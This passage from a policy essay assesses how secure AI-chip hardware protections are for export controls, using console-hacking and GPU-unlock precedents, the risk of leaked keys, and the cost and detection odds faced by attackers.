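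A state would also keep a successful attack secret, which makes the attack harder to detect. Console hackers usually publish, so a lack of announced breaks is some evidence that a console is still secure. Suppose we think there is an even chance that somebody has broken a chip. If that person had a 90% chance of publishing within a year, a year of silence should lower our estimate to about 9%. If a state's break had only a 10% chance of coming to light in that time, the same silence should lower our estimate only to about 47%. The console table counts only announced breaks, so it is a poor guide to a state's progress.

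The way a bypass works can stay secret even when the software that uses it is public. NiceHash gave its software to anyone who wanted it but didn't reveal how the bypass worked, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to fix, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*.

States can also get keys without attacking a chip. The Ritual engineer notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. He speculates that the government could use one to get the keys that Intel and AMD keep for their processors. A foreign government couldn't send Nvidia such a letter, but it could try to recruit or blackmail an employee. Either way, the difficulty of an attack might depend less on the chip's engineering than on how well a few people guard its keys.

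A console only has to check whether a game carries the right signature, while some AI agreements would require knowing what a chip has been computing. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, and his colleagues judged that trusted execution environments could not yet verify this in detail "without directly observing customer code or data", Ansari reports. In a survey, Heim, Girish Sastry and others called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". If they are right, the more ambitious proposals could fail to detect violations even if nobody breaks the chips' security, though a simple licence or location check would have much less to verify.

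### Why it may be too gloomy

A company training a leading model needs around 100,000 unlocked chips. This raises the total cost of an attack that must be repeated on each chip, but not of a class break, in which one exploit works on every chip of the same design.

Unlocked chips also have to keep working. If each had a one in a thousand chance of failing each day, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 100 a day. The Xbox One attack has to succeed again at every start-up, which would be a nuisance in a data centre, though Land's modification to the mining card was permanent. Owners of unlocked chips may also have to avoid official updates. The developer of the free program for the CMP 170HX stopped work on it in late November, and volunteers took over. A hobbyist can rely on volunteers, but a large company would want its own engineers, which adds to the cost.

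Public tools may take longer to appear, because few hobbyists can afford the hardware. Ten CMP 170HX cards cost about $2,500 at August's price, while ten B300s cost about $690,000 in the United States. Renting a chip through the cloud doesn't help someone who needs to open it. Smugglers who rely on other people's methods will therefore probably wait longer, at least until the chips reach the second-hand market. By then, a flaw found in a cheap old chip may also affect a new one that shares its start-up code.

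Millions of console owners would like free games, but most owners of AI chips are probably closer to CNAS's minimally adversarial setting, with little reason to attack their own hardware. With fewer people trying, the protections should take longer to break. However, the chips that matter most for export controls are those that end up with owners who do have a reason to attack them.

Finally, a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If unlocking 100,000 chips by hand took 500 technicians, and each had a one in a thousand chance of exposing the operation in a given year, the chance of exposure would be about 39% a year. For five engineers using a software class break, at the same odds per person, it would be about 0.5%. Forcing an attacker to work on every chip individually therefore makes detection more likely as well as raising the cost, even when the attacker is a state.
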